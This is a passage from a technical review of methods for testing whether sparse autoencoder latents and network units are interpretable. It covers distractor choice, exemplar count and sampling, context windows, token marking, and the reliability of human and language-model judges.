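Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with some of their parts tied to random values. GPT-4o-mini explained 200 latents per kind of autoencoder and judged each explanation on 50 activating texts and 50 random non-activating ones. An ordinary autoencoder averaged 0.90, and one whose latent directions had to stay close to their random starting points averaged 0.88.

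That autoencoder was only partly random. Its directions could move by up to 37 degrees, and its encoder, which determines when each latent is active, could learn freely. When Korznikov and colleagues instead froze the encoder at random values, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7, so scores did fall once the activation patterns themselves were largely random.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders normally on randomised language models. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and scored 100 latents per autoencoder with fuzzing, in which a judge checks whether the right tokens are marked. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while in small models the trained version had a clearer lead. Scores fell near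 chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random code, so that "lemon" had no consistent representation in the network.

The latents from randomised models tended to activate on one token or a few, which makes them easy to explain and to judge correctly. A judge who knows that a latent activates on the word "lemon" will almost never see that word in a random distractor. The high score is correct because the explanation does predict the activations, but it is not evidence that training the network contributed to those activations.

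Whether a distractor counts as near depends on which two readings of the feature it is meant to separate. To separate a latent for the word "lemon" from a latent for the fruit, a researcher would need a text such as "The used car turned out to be a lemon", which activates the first and probably not the second. A distractor about apples wouldn't help, since it involves neither the word nor the fruit.

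In the earlier test by Paulo and colleagues, an autoencoder with entirely untrained weights scored only 0.55 on fuzzing. Together with the newer results, this suggests that latents with no pattern fail easy tests, while almost any latent with a simple pattern passes. People would probably accept the same latents, because a repeated word is at least as easy for a person to notice as for a language model.

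### Photographs from the middle of the range

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran a harder version of the photograph task, of the kind that Borowski and colleagues had proposed. For each unit, 30 Mechanical Turk workers used reference images to choose between two new photographs, the query images. In the easy version, accuracy with photographs as references was about 80% for all nine image networks.

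For two of the networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captioned images, the researchers repeated the experiment with query images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of the unit's activations, but left the reference images at the extremes. Accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile and declined further at the lower percentiles. With synthetic images as references, accuracy at the 99th percentile was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers didn't test synthetic references at the harder levels because scores with them were already fairly low in the original, easier version. Units that people understood well in the easier version did not reliably stay that way, and the size of a unit's drop had little to do with its score in that version.

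The first step moves the strong query images far down the activation ranking, although Zimmermann and colleagues describe it as only a slight increase in difficulty. In the easy version, these images came from just below the 180 strongest photographs. The training set has over a million photographs, so more than 10,000 activate a unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile does.

The weak photograph changed as well. The researchers chose it by the same procedure from the other end of the range, so a strong photograph from the 95th percentile appeared with a weak one from about the 5th. Accuracy may have dropped because the strong photographs showed the unit's pattern less clearly, or because the weak ones were less obviously wrong. Separating these explanations would take four conditions, pairing extreme and moderate strong photographs with extreme and moderate weak ones. With 63 participants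 per condition at $2.79 each, as in the study, this would cost about $700 for one network, before fees and payments for answers that fail the quality checks. By mistake, the original experiment used the same units at all difficulty levels for only 63 of the 80 units. The decline looked much the same when the researchers compared only those 63 units.

They also consider whether the harder task is unfair. Suppose the photographs that activate a unit most strongly show dogs, and those that activate it less strongly, but still strongly, show car wheels. People would learn "dogs" from the references and then have to choose between two photographs, neither of which shows a dog. The researchers argue that a unit with two such behaviours should have separate peaks in its distribution of activations, whereas the distributions they plotted have one peak and taper off smoothly. They therefore expect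 the harder query images to reflect the same behaviour as the easy ones.

The reply has two weaknesses. The plots show 15 units from GoogLeNet, but the harder task used the two ResNets. Dogs and wheels could also produce overlapping ranges of activation that add up to one smooth curve. How much this matters depends on the question. The harder task is unfair if the researcher wants to know whether the strongest inputs share a property, because it tests something else, but a failure on wheels is the correct result if the question is whether those inputs teach people how the unit behaves in general.

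### Distractors that people have and haven't faced

Choosing photographs from a different activation percentile changes how strongly they activate a unit, but not necessarily how closely they resemble the exemplars in meaning. A researcher could measure the effect of meaning alone by showing people the same exemplars once with a random distractor and once with a near one. Chang and colleagues, Subramanian and colleagues, and Paulo and Belrose each used a single rule to choose intruders, so their human results can't show how much a nearer intruder would have lowered accuracy.

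Work on topic models is a natural place to look for such a comparison. In *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021) refined the crowd method of Chang and colleagues for social scientists who use topics as measurements. They found that these researchers report validating their topics less and less often. An R package for validating topics, documented on the R Project site, includes tasks in which people look for an intruding word, set of words or label. These tasks vary what people choose among but not how close the intruder is. A near label also differs from a near sentence, so even a clear result on topics would need repeating with network features.

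### Intruders from another decile

Paulo and Belrose included weaker inputs in an intrusion trial where all five texts activate the same latent. Four texts come from one activation decile and the fifth from another, and the judge has to find the fifth. They used Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, with no human judges.

Accuracy was highest, at 51%, when four texts came from the strongest decile and the intruder from the weakest. Accuracy fell to about 13% when the roles were reversed, well below the 20% expected from guessing. When the four texts came from low deciles, the model did no better than chance, whichever decile the intruder came from.

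A high score in this test is evidence against a latent that simply switches on for one kind of input, because its strong and weak texts would look alike and the judge would have to guess. The 51% is evidence that the content of the texts often changes with strength, and Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents can't be both on-or-off and limited to a single meaning. They also considered latents that measure a degree, such as how positive a review is. For these, strong intruders among weak texts should be about as easy to find as weak ones among strong texts, but they clearly weren't.

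Random guessing would score 20%, so at 13% the model must have tended to pick the wrong texts. Perhaps the four weak texts had little in common, so the strong one looked like the clearest example of some pattern and one of the weak ones looked out of place. People might well make the same mistake, but finding out would require a test with human judges.

### Altered copies

A near distractor still differs from the exemplars in many ways, including its length, style and setting, while an altered copy differs in only one. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly activate a unit of Inception V1 and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. They compared all possible positions of the square, then used the copy that activated the unit most as the right answer and the copy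 that activated it least as the distractor. People were given nine reference images and had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. If the unit responds to dogs' eyes, for example, both copies may show a dog, but only one shows its eyes.

The researchers assigned 50 crowd workers to each of five conditions.

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% (± 4 points) |
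| Photographs, or other combinations and versions of the images | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60% (± 3 points) |

People who saw no references were right 60% of the time, whereas people without references in the original task by Borowski and colleagues were close to chance. The square in this task probably provided a clue, because a person can guess that the copy with the main object still visible activates the unit more. The researchers examined several such strategies. The fair baseline is therefore 60%, and the references added about seven points to it.

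Borowski and colleagues found a far higher accuracy, 92%, with photographs on the same network than the occlusion task produced. The two studies tested different units, and one ran in a laboratory and the other online. Running the study online is unlikely to explain the gap, because the 2021 team repeated part of the earlier experiment on Mechanical Turk and found the same advantage for photographs. Two researchers also did the occlusion task and scored in the same range as the crowd workers. Most of the gap probably comes from the task, because recognising the kind of photograph that activates a unit is much easier than knowing which part of it causes the activation.

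*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) applies the idea to latents, using two collections of synthetic images in which one attribute changes at a time. It measures whether a latent that corresponds to the attribute responds selectively and in the right direction. The study doesn't test judges, but image pairs like these would also make good trials for people.

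In text, the smallest alterations can be changes in word order. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies written descriptions of a language model's internal state at one point in a text. It pairs sentences such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", gives a language model the description from each sentence in turn, and asks who lent the book. A description that mentions only the lending of a book gets no credit, because it fits both sentences. The same pair would test whether a judge understands a feature that responds to the lender and not to the book.

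### Distractors that activate the feature

The closer a distractor comes to the exemplars, the more likely it is to activate the feature after all. Such a distractor is faulty. Even a judge who knows exactly what the feature responds to sees nothing wrong with it, and can only guess among the items. If a share $c$ of the trials is faulty and each trial has $k$ options, the best accuracy to expect is

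$$A_{\max} = (1-c) + \frac{c}{k}$$

The protein study took its intruders from the activation peaks of other latents, in proteins that supplied none of the target latent's stretches. The target latent still fired somewhere in the intruder in 329 of the 5,640 trials, so $c$ was 5.8%. With five options, this limits accuracy to about 95%. The study counts a latent as firing only when it reaches 60% of its maximum activation, so some of the remaining intruders may have activated the target weakly.

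The faulty trials made no visible difference. The model judge was right in 38.3% of them and 34.0% of the others, a difference that is not significant and runs in the unexpected direction. Excluding the faulty trials changed its accuracy only from 34.3% to 34.0%. Faulty trials lower the maximum accuracy a judge can reach, but this judge was so far below that maximum that lowering it had little effect. The intruder's position in the list mattered far more. The judge found it 28% of the time when it came first and 40% of the time when it came last.

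A few latents were affected much more than the average. Faulty trials were concentrated among the latents that activate most often. For feature 915, one of these latents, the intruder activated the latent in 22 of 24 trials. The formula gives it a ceiling of 27%, so it was very unlikely to reach the study's 50% threshold however clear its pattern was. It did reach 50% on its clean trials, but there were only two.

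Unchecked intruders could also distort comparisons, because a set of features that activate often will score worse than a set that activate rarely, even when people could recognise both equally well. Neurons usually activate more often than latents, so the bias would favour latents.

Researchers can avoid faulty distractors by running the network on every distractor and discarding those that activate the feature, as Paulo and Belrose do with their ordinary intruders. The rule can be strict for latents, since most of their activations are exactly zero. Nearly every photograph produces some activation in a channel of an image network, so the researcher has to choose a cutoff.

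Distractors that pass the check can still fit the latent's pattern, because a latent sometimes stays at zero on an input that plainly fits, for instance when another latent covers that input. A sentence about grapefruit that fails to activate the citrus latent is a valid distractor according to the recorded activations, but a judge who has understood "citrus" will get it wrong. Researchers should leave such sentences out if they want to know whether people can see a common property in the exemplars, and keep them if they want to know whether people can predict the latent's activations.

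## How many exemplars are shown, and which

When a test has no written explanation, the judge learns the feature from its exemplars. One sentence about squeezing a lemon over a fish could stand for citrus, fruit or cooking, and each additional sentence rules out some of these readings. But additional sentences also reveal whatever else the feature responds to, so showing more exemplars can change a score for reasons that have little to do with coherence.

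### One reference image or nine

In their second experiment, Borowski and colleagues again asked people to choose between two new photographs, but varied the example images. People saw either one or nine strongly activating images, either alone or with an equal number of weakly activating ones.

All 23 participants used all four displays. On each display, they each did 20 main trials with photographs as references and 20 with synthetic images, for a total of 160 main trials per participant. The 80 channels came from five layers of Inception V1, and the researchers rotated them across the displays so that no display had an easier set.

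| Reference images | Accuracy with photographs | Accuracy with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| One strong image | 73% (± 4 points) | 64% (± 5 points) |
| Nine strong and nine weak images | 91% (± 3 points) | 72% (± 4 points) |

The larger display added 18 points for photographs but only 8 for synthetic images. A single photograph was about as useful as 18 synthetic images. Under a simple model where people either know the answer or guess, they knew it in 46% of trials with one photograph and 82% with the full set.

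The two rows differ in both the number of strong images and the presence of weak ones, so the 18-point difference is their combined effect. Borowski and colleagues report that each addition tended to improve accuracy on its own. The strong new photograph also ranked between 91st and 110th for its channel in trials with nine references, but in the top 40 in trials with one. That should have made the one-reference trials a little easier, so the difference may slightly understate the benefit of the larger display. This bias is probably small, since all of these photographs come from the extreme end of a ranking of 50,000.

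The researchers chose nine images because participants in a pilot study preferred nine to four. The experiment didn't test any number between one and nine, so it can't show where the gains level off.

The kind of exemplar can matter as much as the number. In the first experiment, only four of ten people chose correctly for one channel when they saw synthetic images, but nine of ten did when they saw photographs. For another channel, the scores were reversed. Borowski and colleagues suspect that the images in the unhelpful sets were too varied. These were the hardest cases among 45 channels, with ten answers each, so luck must account for some of the gap. Still, a researcher who had used only one kind of image would have attributed the low score to the channel rather than to the images.

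### Why more exemplars can help an incoherent feature

Suppose a polysemantic feature activates equally often on sentences about dogs and sentences about cars. An intrusion trial shows a random sample of its exemplars and one intruder sentence about tax. An ideal judge notices every match between items and picks the intruder at random from the items that match no other.

With two exemplars, there is a 50% chance that both show the same meaning, in which case the judge finds the intruder. Otherwise the trial contains one dog sentence, one car sentence and one tax sentence, and the judge has to guess among the three. The expected accuracy is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13$, or 67%.

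With four exemplars, a split of two dogs and two cars causes no trouble, because only the tax sentence lacks a partner. The judge is in difficulty only when three exemplars share one meaning and the fourth has the other. Then two items match nothing, and the judge picks the wrong one half the time. For any number $n$ of exemplars from three upwards, such a lone exemplar turns up with probability $n/2^{\,n-1}$, so the expected accuracy is

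$$A_n = 1-\frac{n}{2^{\,n}}$$

This gives 75% for four exemplars and 98% for nine. The table compares this feature with three others, including one whose second meaning accounts for only a tenth of its activating inputs.

| Exemplars | One meaning | Two equally common meanings | Two meanings, 90% and 10% | No two exemplars alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 67% | 88% | 33% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 85% | 20% |
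| 9 | 100% | 98% | 81% | 10% |

The dog-and-car feature is no more coherent in the bottom row than in the top one, but its score is 31 points higher, almost the same as that of a feature with one meaning. A feature with no pattern is easier to identify with nine exemplars, because a guess is less likely to be right. The score of the feature with a rare second meaning falls, because a single odd exemplar is more likely to appear among nine than among four and can be mistaken for the intruder. With far more exemplars, the rare meaning would usually appear at least twice and the score would rise again.

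Real judges miss matches and may expect a single theme, so actual scores would be lower. But the calculation shows why a fixed threshold is risky. Trials in the Boltz-1 protein study had four exemplars, so a latent with two equally common and obvious meanings could comfortably pass the study's 50% threshold. Paulo and Belrose also used four exemplars, and place latents that score above 80% in their highest interpretability group. The same latent would have an expected score just below 80%.

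Extra exemplars have the opposite effect on ratings. If a judge sees two exemplars of the dog-and-car feature, there is a 50% chance that they share a meaning and get a high rating. With nine exemplars, the chance that all share a meaning is 0.4%, so the judge will almost certainly see both meanings. A researcher who wants to detect polysemantic features should therefore show raters many exemplars, but doing the same in an intrusion test can make those features harder to detect.

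Polysemantic channels could also account for part of the gain in the photograph task. If a channel responds to both dogs and cars, a judge who sees one reference photograph of a dog and then has to recognise a car can only guess. If the two meanings are equally common, this happens half the time, and the expected accuracy is 75%. With nine references, at least one will almost always match the strong new photograph, so accuracy rises to nearly 100% even though the judge still sees no property common to all the references.

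### Exemplars from strong and weak activations

Researchers also have to decide which part of the activation range to show. Each intrusion trial in Paulo and Belrose drew on a single activation decile. People scored 65% on average overall and 78% in the highest deciles. If they answered equally many trials in each decile, their average in the other deciles was modestly lower, at roughly 60% to 64%, depending on how many deciles count as the highest.

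On the curve for all ten deciles, accuracy was up to 20 points higher for the strongest exemplars than for the weakest. Paulo and Belrose do not say in the main text whether people or a language model answered those trials. Accuracy for the most interpretable latents stayed above 75% even in the low deciles, which they take as a sign that weak activations can carry information about what a latent does. A researcher who showed only the strongest exemplars would have missed this and reported a higher average.

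Taking all the exemplars from one decile can hide changes in what a latent responds to. For example, a latent might respond to dogs in its five strongest deciles and to car wheels in its five weakest. Every trial would show either four dogs or four wheels, so an ideal judge would score 100%. If the researcher drew the four exemplars from the whole range instead, the latent would behave like the dog-and-car feature and score 75%. The average over deciles measures whether each level of activation has a recognisable pattern, even if the pattern differs between levels. Using intruders from another decile is one way to look for such differences.

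### Explanations written from different exemplars

The same choice affects tests based on explanations, because explanations are written from a set of exemplars. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing exemplars for more than 500 latents. They had Llama 3.1 70B explain each latent from 40 texts that activated it. These were either the texts that activated it most strongly, a random sample of all activating texts, or a stratified sample with texts from every decile. Language models then scored each explanation with detection and fuzzing, and no people took part in the comparison.

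Explanations based on the strongest texts scored lowest on average, and the two kinds of broader sample produced nearly identical scores. Explanations from the strongest texts were concise and specific. They were better at rejecting non-activating texts but missed more of the weakly activating ones, and their accuracy fell faster towards the low deciles.

This result depends on the scoring set, which had ten activating texts from each decile. Suppose the explanation of the citrus latent is "lemons", and only the three strongest deciles are about lemons. A judge who applies it literally gets 30 of the 100 activating texts and all 100 non-activating texts right, for a score of 65%. If all the activating texts came from the strongest decile, the same explanation would score 100%. Paulo and colleagues make the same objection to studies that write explanations from the strongest texts and then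 test them on a narrow part of the range.

Two of their latents show that neither kind of sample is always better. The first responds to the word "buffer" and its relatives. The explanation based on the strongest texts described buffers as things that separate or protect, and scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. The explanation based on the whole range also included cushions, "buff" and the television character Buffy, and scored 0.95 and 0.93. The second latent responds to food, often leftovers. The explanation based on the strongest texts scored 0.89 on both tests. The one based on the random sample vaguely described words near prepositions and articles, and scored 0.57 and 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

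A person who read these random texts might also have missed the food and rated the second latent as incoherent. The strongest exemplars can make a feature look narrower than it is, while a random sample can hide a pattern that is present in the strongest ones.

Showing the model more exemplars raised its scores slightly. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, caution that the gain may come from more general explanations rather than more accurate ones. A test that uses random distractors would hardly distinguish the two.

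### Drawing the exemplars again

Even when the selection rule stays the same, the texts shown depend partly on chance. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues measured how much this affects automatic scores. They used 239 autoencoder latents from the small Pythia-160M and 159 from Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. For each latent, they drew ten texts at random from the 100 that activated it most strongly, and Gemini Flash wrote an explanation and scored it. They repeated this process five times. As in the previous study, language models did all the judging.

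They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient, a standard measure of reliability:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of scores between latents, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated scores of the same latent. A coefficient of 1 means every latent gets the same score each time. A coefficient near 0 means two scores of the same latent are no more alike than scores of two different latents. Researchers usually call values below 0.50 poor. Purity, the fourth metric in the table, measures whether the texts that activate a latent most strongly are the ones that express the described concept.

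| Metric | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.021 | −0.049 |
| Detection | 0.178 | 0.071 |
| Fuzzing | 0.349 | 0.162 |
| Purity | −0.010 | −0.078 |

All eight coefficients are poor. Four are slightly negative because estimates of a value near zero can fall below it. When van der Ben and colleagues reworded the explanations but kept the same scoring texts, the coefficient for simulation was 0.86 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus. So the language model judge can be consistent, and the low values come from redrawing the texts.

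Some of the coefficients probably exaggerate how unreliable the scores are. The average simulation score on Pythia was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws. With more than 200 latents, differences between individual texts should nearly cancel out, so something common to a whole draw must have moved the scores. The version of the coefficient that the researchers used for draws counts such a shift as unreliability, although adding the same amount to every latent's score would not change their order. Purity averages also varied widely, from 0.30 to 0.62. Detection and fuzzing averages hardly moved, so their low coefficients need another explanation, possibly that the latents barely differed and so could not be ranked consistently. Fuzzing scores on Pythia averaged about 0.54, where guessing gives 0.50.

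Rankings provide a useful check because a shift common to all scores doesn't change them. Van der Ben and colleagues listed the ten and the twenty highest-scoring latents in each draw and compared the lists. For simulation, detection and purity, the lists from two draws overlapped about as much as random lists would, or less. Two random lists of ten out of 239 latents share 0.4 latents on average. A researcher who picked the ten "most interpretable" latents from one draw would probably find at most one of them in the top ten of the next.

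The explanations changed much less than the scores. For one latent, all five explanations were nearly identical and the detection score stayed at 0.65, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes mainly from the texts used for scoring. A human intrusion trial doesn't separate the texts used for explanation from those used for scoring, because the judge learns the pattern from the same exemplars they have to choose among.

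Averaging over several draws helps if there is some consistent signal to recover. If one draw has reliability $r$, a standard formula from psychological testing gives the reliability of an average over $m$ draws:

$$r_m = \frac{m\,r}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

For fuzzing on Pythia, five draws would raise the reliability from 0.35 to 0.73. Detection would rise from 0.18 to only 0.52, and would need about 14 draws to reach 0.75. For simulation and purity, the formula gives no improvement from more draws, because their coefficients are at or below zero.

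Some human studies already average over different selections of exemplars. Paulo and Belrose sampled new exemplars for each trial, and Borowski and colleagues gave different participants different photographs. When everyone in a rating study sees the same exemplars, adding judges reduces the noise from differences between people but not the noise from the choice of exemplars. The study by van der Ben and colleagues doesn't show how large the noise from exemplar choice is for human judges, who might handle an unusual set of texts better or worse than a language model does.

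### Exemplars from another collection of texts

Researchers were concerned about the choice of exemplars before sparse autoencoders were applied to language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They found that the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly could seem to share one simple concept in one text collection and a different concept in another. They called this an "interpretability illusion" and recommended testing interpretations on several collections.

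Van der Ben and colleagues found a similar problem in 2026, again with language models as judges. They drew exemplars from the Pile (the autoencoders' training data), C4 web pages, Wikipedia articles and computer code. Reliability coefficients across the four collections ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. Some disagreement is legitimate, since a latent for programming syntax should look different on Wikipedia. But the Pile and C4 are both general collections, and their top ten latents by simulation score overlapped less than random lists would.

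The text collection also determines how many features a researcher can test. In the autoencoder with about 131,000 latents that Paulo and colleagues studied, 30% of the latents in an average layer activated no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens of web text, compared with 15% on text closer to the autoencoder's training data. Their procedure uses 40 activating texts to write an explanation and another 100 to score it, so a researcher has few texts to choose from for latents this rare.

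Requiring more exemplars leaves even fewer latents to study. On Apertus, van der Ben and colleagues found 264 latents with at least one activating text in some collection, but only 130 with ten. A study that requires ten exemplars would leave out about half of these latents, and its average score would describe only those that activate often enough to qualify.

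## How much context is shown, and what is marked

After choosing exemplars, a researcher must decide how much of each to show. A language model computes a latent's activation on a token from that token and all the text before it, so the display can range from one word to a whole document. The researcher can also mark the activating tokens or leave the judge to guess them.

### The activating word alone

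Chang and colleagues showed their judges single words, as did Subramanian and colleagues. This was a natural choice because topic models and word embeddings treat a word the same way whatever text surrounds it. Some latents would suit this display too. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe one that activates most strongly on "forever" in varied sentences, and another that activates on words beginning with "gu", such as "guarana" and "gucci". A bare list of words makes both patterns obvious, while whole sentences can obscure them. For example, a public database describes one latent as being about energetic social activities and atmospheres, although its strongest token is always "lively", in passages about debates, music and places.

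Many other latents activate on a much wider range of tokens. Mendoza-Smith found that most latents in his compressed autoencoders had no close counterpart in a standard autoencoder. The median latent in this group activated on tokens about as varied as 220 to 250 equally common tokens. A sample of these tokens would probably look like random vocabulary. His measure counts weak activations as well as strong ones, so the tokens that activate a latent most strongly might be less varied.

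Showing a single word is also not enough when the latent responds to a phrase. Paulo and colleagues give an example in their prompt, a made-up feature for idioms that activates on several words of "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The words with the highest activations include "moon", "cows" and "eye", and someone who saw only those three would not think of idioms. Paulo and Belrose show whole passages because many of their latents activate on several tokens, sometimes in a row.

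### What a window leaves out

Most researchers show a window of text around the activating tokens. Recent studies have used windows of similar size but marked them differently.

| Study | Window | Marks | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendoza-Smith | 16 tokens | The activating token | Language models |
| Paulo and Belrose | 32 tokens | All activating tokens, and random tokens in the intruder | The researchers and language models |
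| Meng and colleagues | The strongest token and up to 18 tokens on either side | The strongest token, plus a second kind of mark for tokens with at least 60% of its activation | A language model |
| *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* | 33 amino acids | Those above 60% of the window's highest activation, with a real pattern copied onto the intruder | A language model |

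The three text studies examine language models that process text from left to right, so nothing after a token can affect its activation. In Meng and colleagues' longest window, 18 of the 37 tokens come after the strongest activation and so cannot have caused it, although they may help the judge understand the passage. Meng and colleagues warn the judge about this in their prompt.

The text that caused the activation may lie outside the window that judges see. Mendoza-Smith ran sequences of 128 tokens through the network but showed his judges only 16. Suppose a latent activates on "it" when the word refers to a citrus fruit mentioned 50 tokens earlier. The judge sees "Then she cut it in half" and "By morning it had rolled under the table", with "it" marked in both. The judge would probably conclude that the latent responds to the word "it", and might give the latent a high coherence grade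 based on that mistaken interpretation.

Paulo and colleagues found that 32-token windows are enough to explain most latents well, but they expect to miss latents that depend on longer passages. With longer windows, they would have to show the explaining model fewer exemplars or pay for a stronger model. They also tried slightly different lengths, with language models doing all the explaining and judging, and found no significant change in the scores. That result is weak evidence about latents that depend on distant text, because a few such latents would hardly change the median score, and a slightly longer window might still leave out the relevant text.

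The length of the text that the network reads also matters. In Paulo and colleagues' autoencoder with about 131,000 latents, 15% of the latents never activated on blocks of 256 tokens, but only 5% never activated on blocks of 1,024, the length used in training. Some latents may activate only after a long run of text, and judges would never see them in a test built from short blocks.

A researcher can check whether a window contains enough context by running the network on the window alone. If the latent no longer activates, the judge is missing something that the network used. This check takes little effort compared with collecting human answers.

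Much longer passages would solve one problem but create others. An intrusion trial with five passages of 32 tokens comes to roughly 120 English words. With 256 tokens each, it would take about four minutes to read, and most of the text would be unrelated to the latent. Judges might also start to respond to the subject of the passage. Meng and colleagues tell their model to judge the marked token in its context and give no credit for a shared topic. That instruction suits a latent for a word or a grammatical role, but it would penalize a latent that tracks the topic of a passage.

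The researchers also inspected 200 randomly chosen latents from an autoencoder for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. For 155 of them, the strongest exemplars showed no sufficiently coherent pattern. That is a much worse result than Paulo and Belrose's, whose human judges scored below 30% on only one latent in seven. The two studies differ in the model, the autoencoder, the exemplars and the question, so the gap can't be attributed to the display. Some of the 155 may depend on text that the inspectors couldn't see, and a judge can't distinguish such a latent from one with no pattern.

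Neither of these studies measured how window length affects people's judgments. Paulo and Belrose always showed 32 tokens with marks, and the annotators in *C2R* always saw exemplars with the active tokens highlighted. None of these human studies of latents showed people the same exemplars in short and long windows, with and without marks, which would be necessary to isolate the effect.

### Marks that give the answer away

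Marks show the judge which part of a passage matters. The intruder has no activating tokens, so Paulo and Belrose mark random tokens in it, as many as the exemplars have marked on average, rounded down. If they average over the four exemplars in the trial, the intruder can never stand out by having the most or the fewest marks.

The positions of the marks can still reveal the intruder. Suppose a latent always activates on two neighbouring tokens, so that each exemplar has one two-token mark. If the intruder's two marked tokens are chosen at random from a passage of 32, they are neighbours only about 6% of the time. In the other 94% of trials, the intruder has two separate marks, and a judge could find it without reading the text. Counting lucky guesses, this judge would score about 95%. Paulo and Belrose don't report how well a rule based only on the marks would do in their trials, so it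 is unknown how much such cues contributed to their human scores.

In the protein study, each window is centred on the point where a latent activates most strongly, so the middle of an exemplar is always marked. Random marks on the intruder usually miss the middle. A simple rule that picked the window with an unmarked centre found the intruder 80.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The researchers therefore copied real marking patterns. To make an intruder, they took a window where a different latent peaked and replaced its marks with the pattern from one of the target latent's own windows that did not appear in the trial. If the target's window had marks at positions 15, 17 and 20, the intruder got marks at the same positions, whatever amino acids were there. This kept the number of marks, their spacing and their distance from the centre realistic. A rule that used only the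 positions now found the intruder 20.4% of the time, about the same as guessing.

One small cue remained, because the copied pattern could come from a different activation decile than the four exemplars and so have a different number of marks. Picking the window whose count was furthest from the median identified the intruder 24.2% of the time. The language model judge seems to have used this cue. It was right in 48% of the 898 trials in which the intruder had the most unusual count, compared with 32% of the others. The researchers estimate that the cue accounts for about 3 percentage points of the judge's 34.3% overall accuracy, or roughly a fifth of its margin over guessing. Copying a pattern from the same decile as the exemplars should remove most of this cue.

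Copying the positions leaves the amino acids under the marks unchanged, so the judge can still use the shortcut that the matched distractors revealed. In the trials without the unusual count, the rule based only on which amino acids were marked scored 37.1%, compared with the judge's 31.7%. The judge also saw the protein's name and up to five nearby annotations from a database. This information barely changed accuracy on 20 control latents, but each control responded to a single amino acid, so the extra context could add little. The researchers didn't run the main trials without this information or with human judges.

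Marks also show little about where a latent does not activate. Ten of the 17 latents that passed the protein study's threshold activated on at most 18% of the occurrences of their preferred amino acid, even counting weaker activations. Four marked histidines look much the same whether the latent activates on every histidine or only on those in one rare motif. In a separate step, a language model wrote descriptions of the 17 latents. The data supported all of its claims about the amino acid, but only 11 of its 16 testable claims about the amino acid's surroundings.

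### Fuzzing with marks and detection without them

The effect of marks is clearest in a comparison of fuzzing, where the judge checks marked tokens, and detection, where the judge reads an unmarked passage.

Suppose a latent activates on "is", but only in technical instructions. Its explanation is just "the word 'is'", and a judge applies that literally to 100 activating and 100 random non-activating passages. In fuzzing, the activating passages have "is" marked, and the others each have one random token marked. The judge accepts every marked "is" and rejects nearly everything else. In detection, the judge accepts every passage that contains "is", including those that aren't technical instructions.

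If a share $p$ of the non-activating passages contains the word, the detection score is $1-p/2$. If the word occurs once in a passage of 32 tokens, a random mark lands on it one time in 32, so the fuzzing score is $1-p/64$.

| Explanation | Non-activating passages that contain it | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "lemon" | 0.1% | 99.95% | Almost 100% |
| The word "is" | 40% | 80% | 99.4% |
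| Any linking verb | 90% | 55% | 98.6% |

The shares of passages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact values. Detection penalises an explanation that ignores context only if the word is common. For a rare word such as "lemon", neither score shows that the latent activates only in recipes.

Paulo and colleagues report a real latent of this kind, with a fuzzing score of 0.90 and a detection score of 0.43. The explanation was about verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal or descriptive tone. When "is needed" was marked in a sentence about the software Magento, the judge correctly accepted the marks, but it wrongly rejected the same passage without them. It also accepted passages that contained a suitable verb but didn't activate the latent, which could explain why the score was below the 0.50 expected from guessing.

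They recommend using both tests, because the difference can show whether a judge is right for the correct reason. An explanation can also describe the context correctly without identifying the right tokens. For another latent, the explanation correctly conveyed that the passages tended to mention movement, but the judge picked the wrong words when predicting activations token by token. In "three months to close down", the judge missed the activation on the last words.

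Across Paulo and Belrose's 56 latents, human intrusion scores correlated more strongly with fuzzing scores (0.69) than with detection scores (0.50). The human judges and the fuzzing judge both saw marked tokens, so we would expect this if people relied heavily on the marks. With so few latents, some of the difference could be chance.

### Scoring without a judge who understands the marks

Paulo and Belrose also tested example embedding scoring, which takes much less compute. A small language model with 22 million parameters turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar content get similar lists. The method then checks whether a new activating passage lies closer to the latent's exemplars than to passages that don't activate it. It uses neither an explanation nor a judge that answers questions.

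For an activating passage with embedding $\mathbf{q}^+$, the difference is

$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(\mathbf{q}^+,\mathbf{e}_i^+)-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(\mathbf{q}^+,\mathbf{e}_i^-)\right)$$

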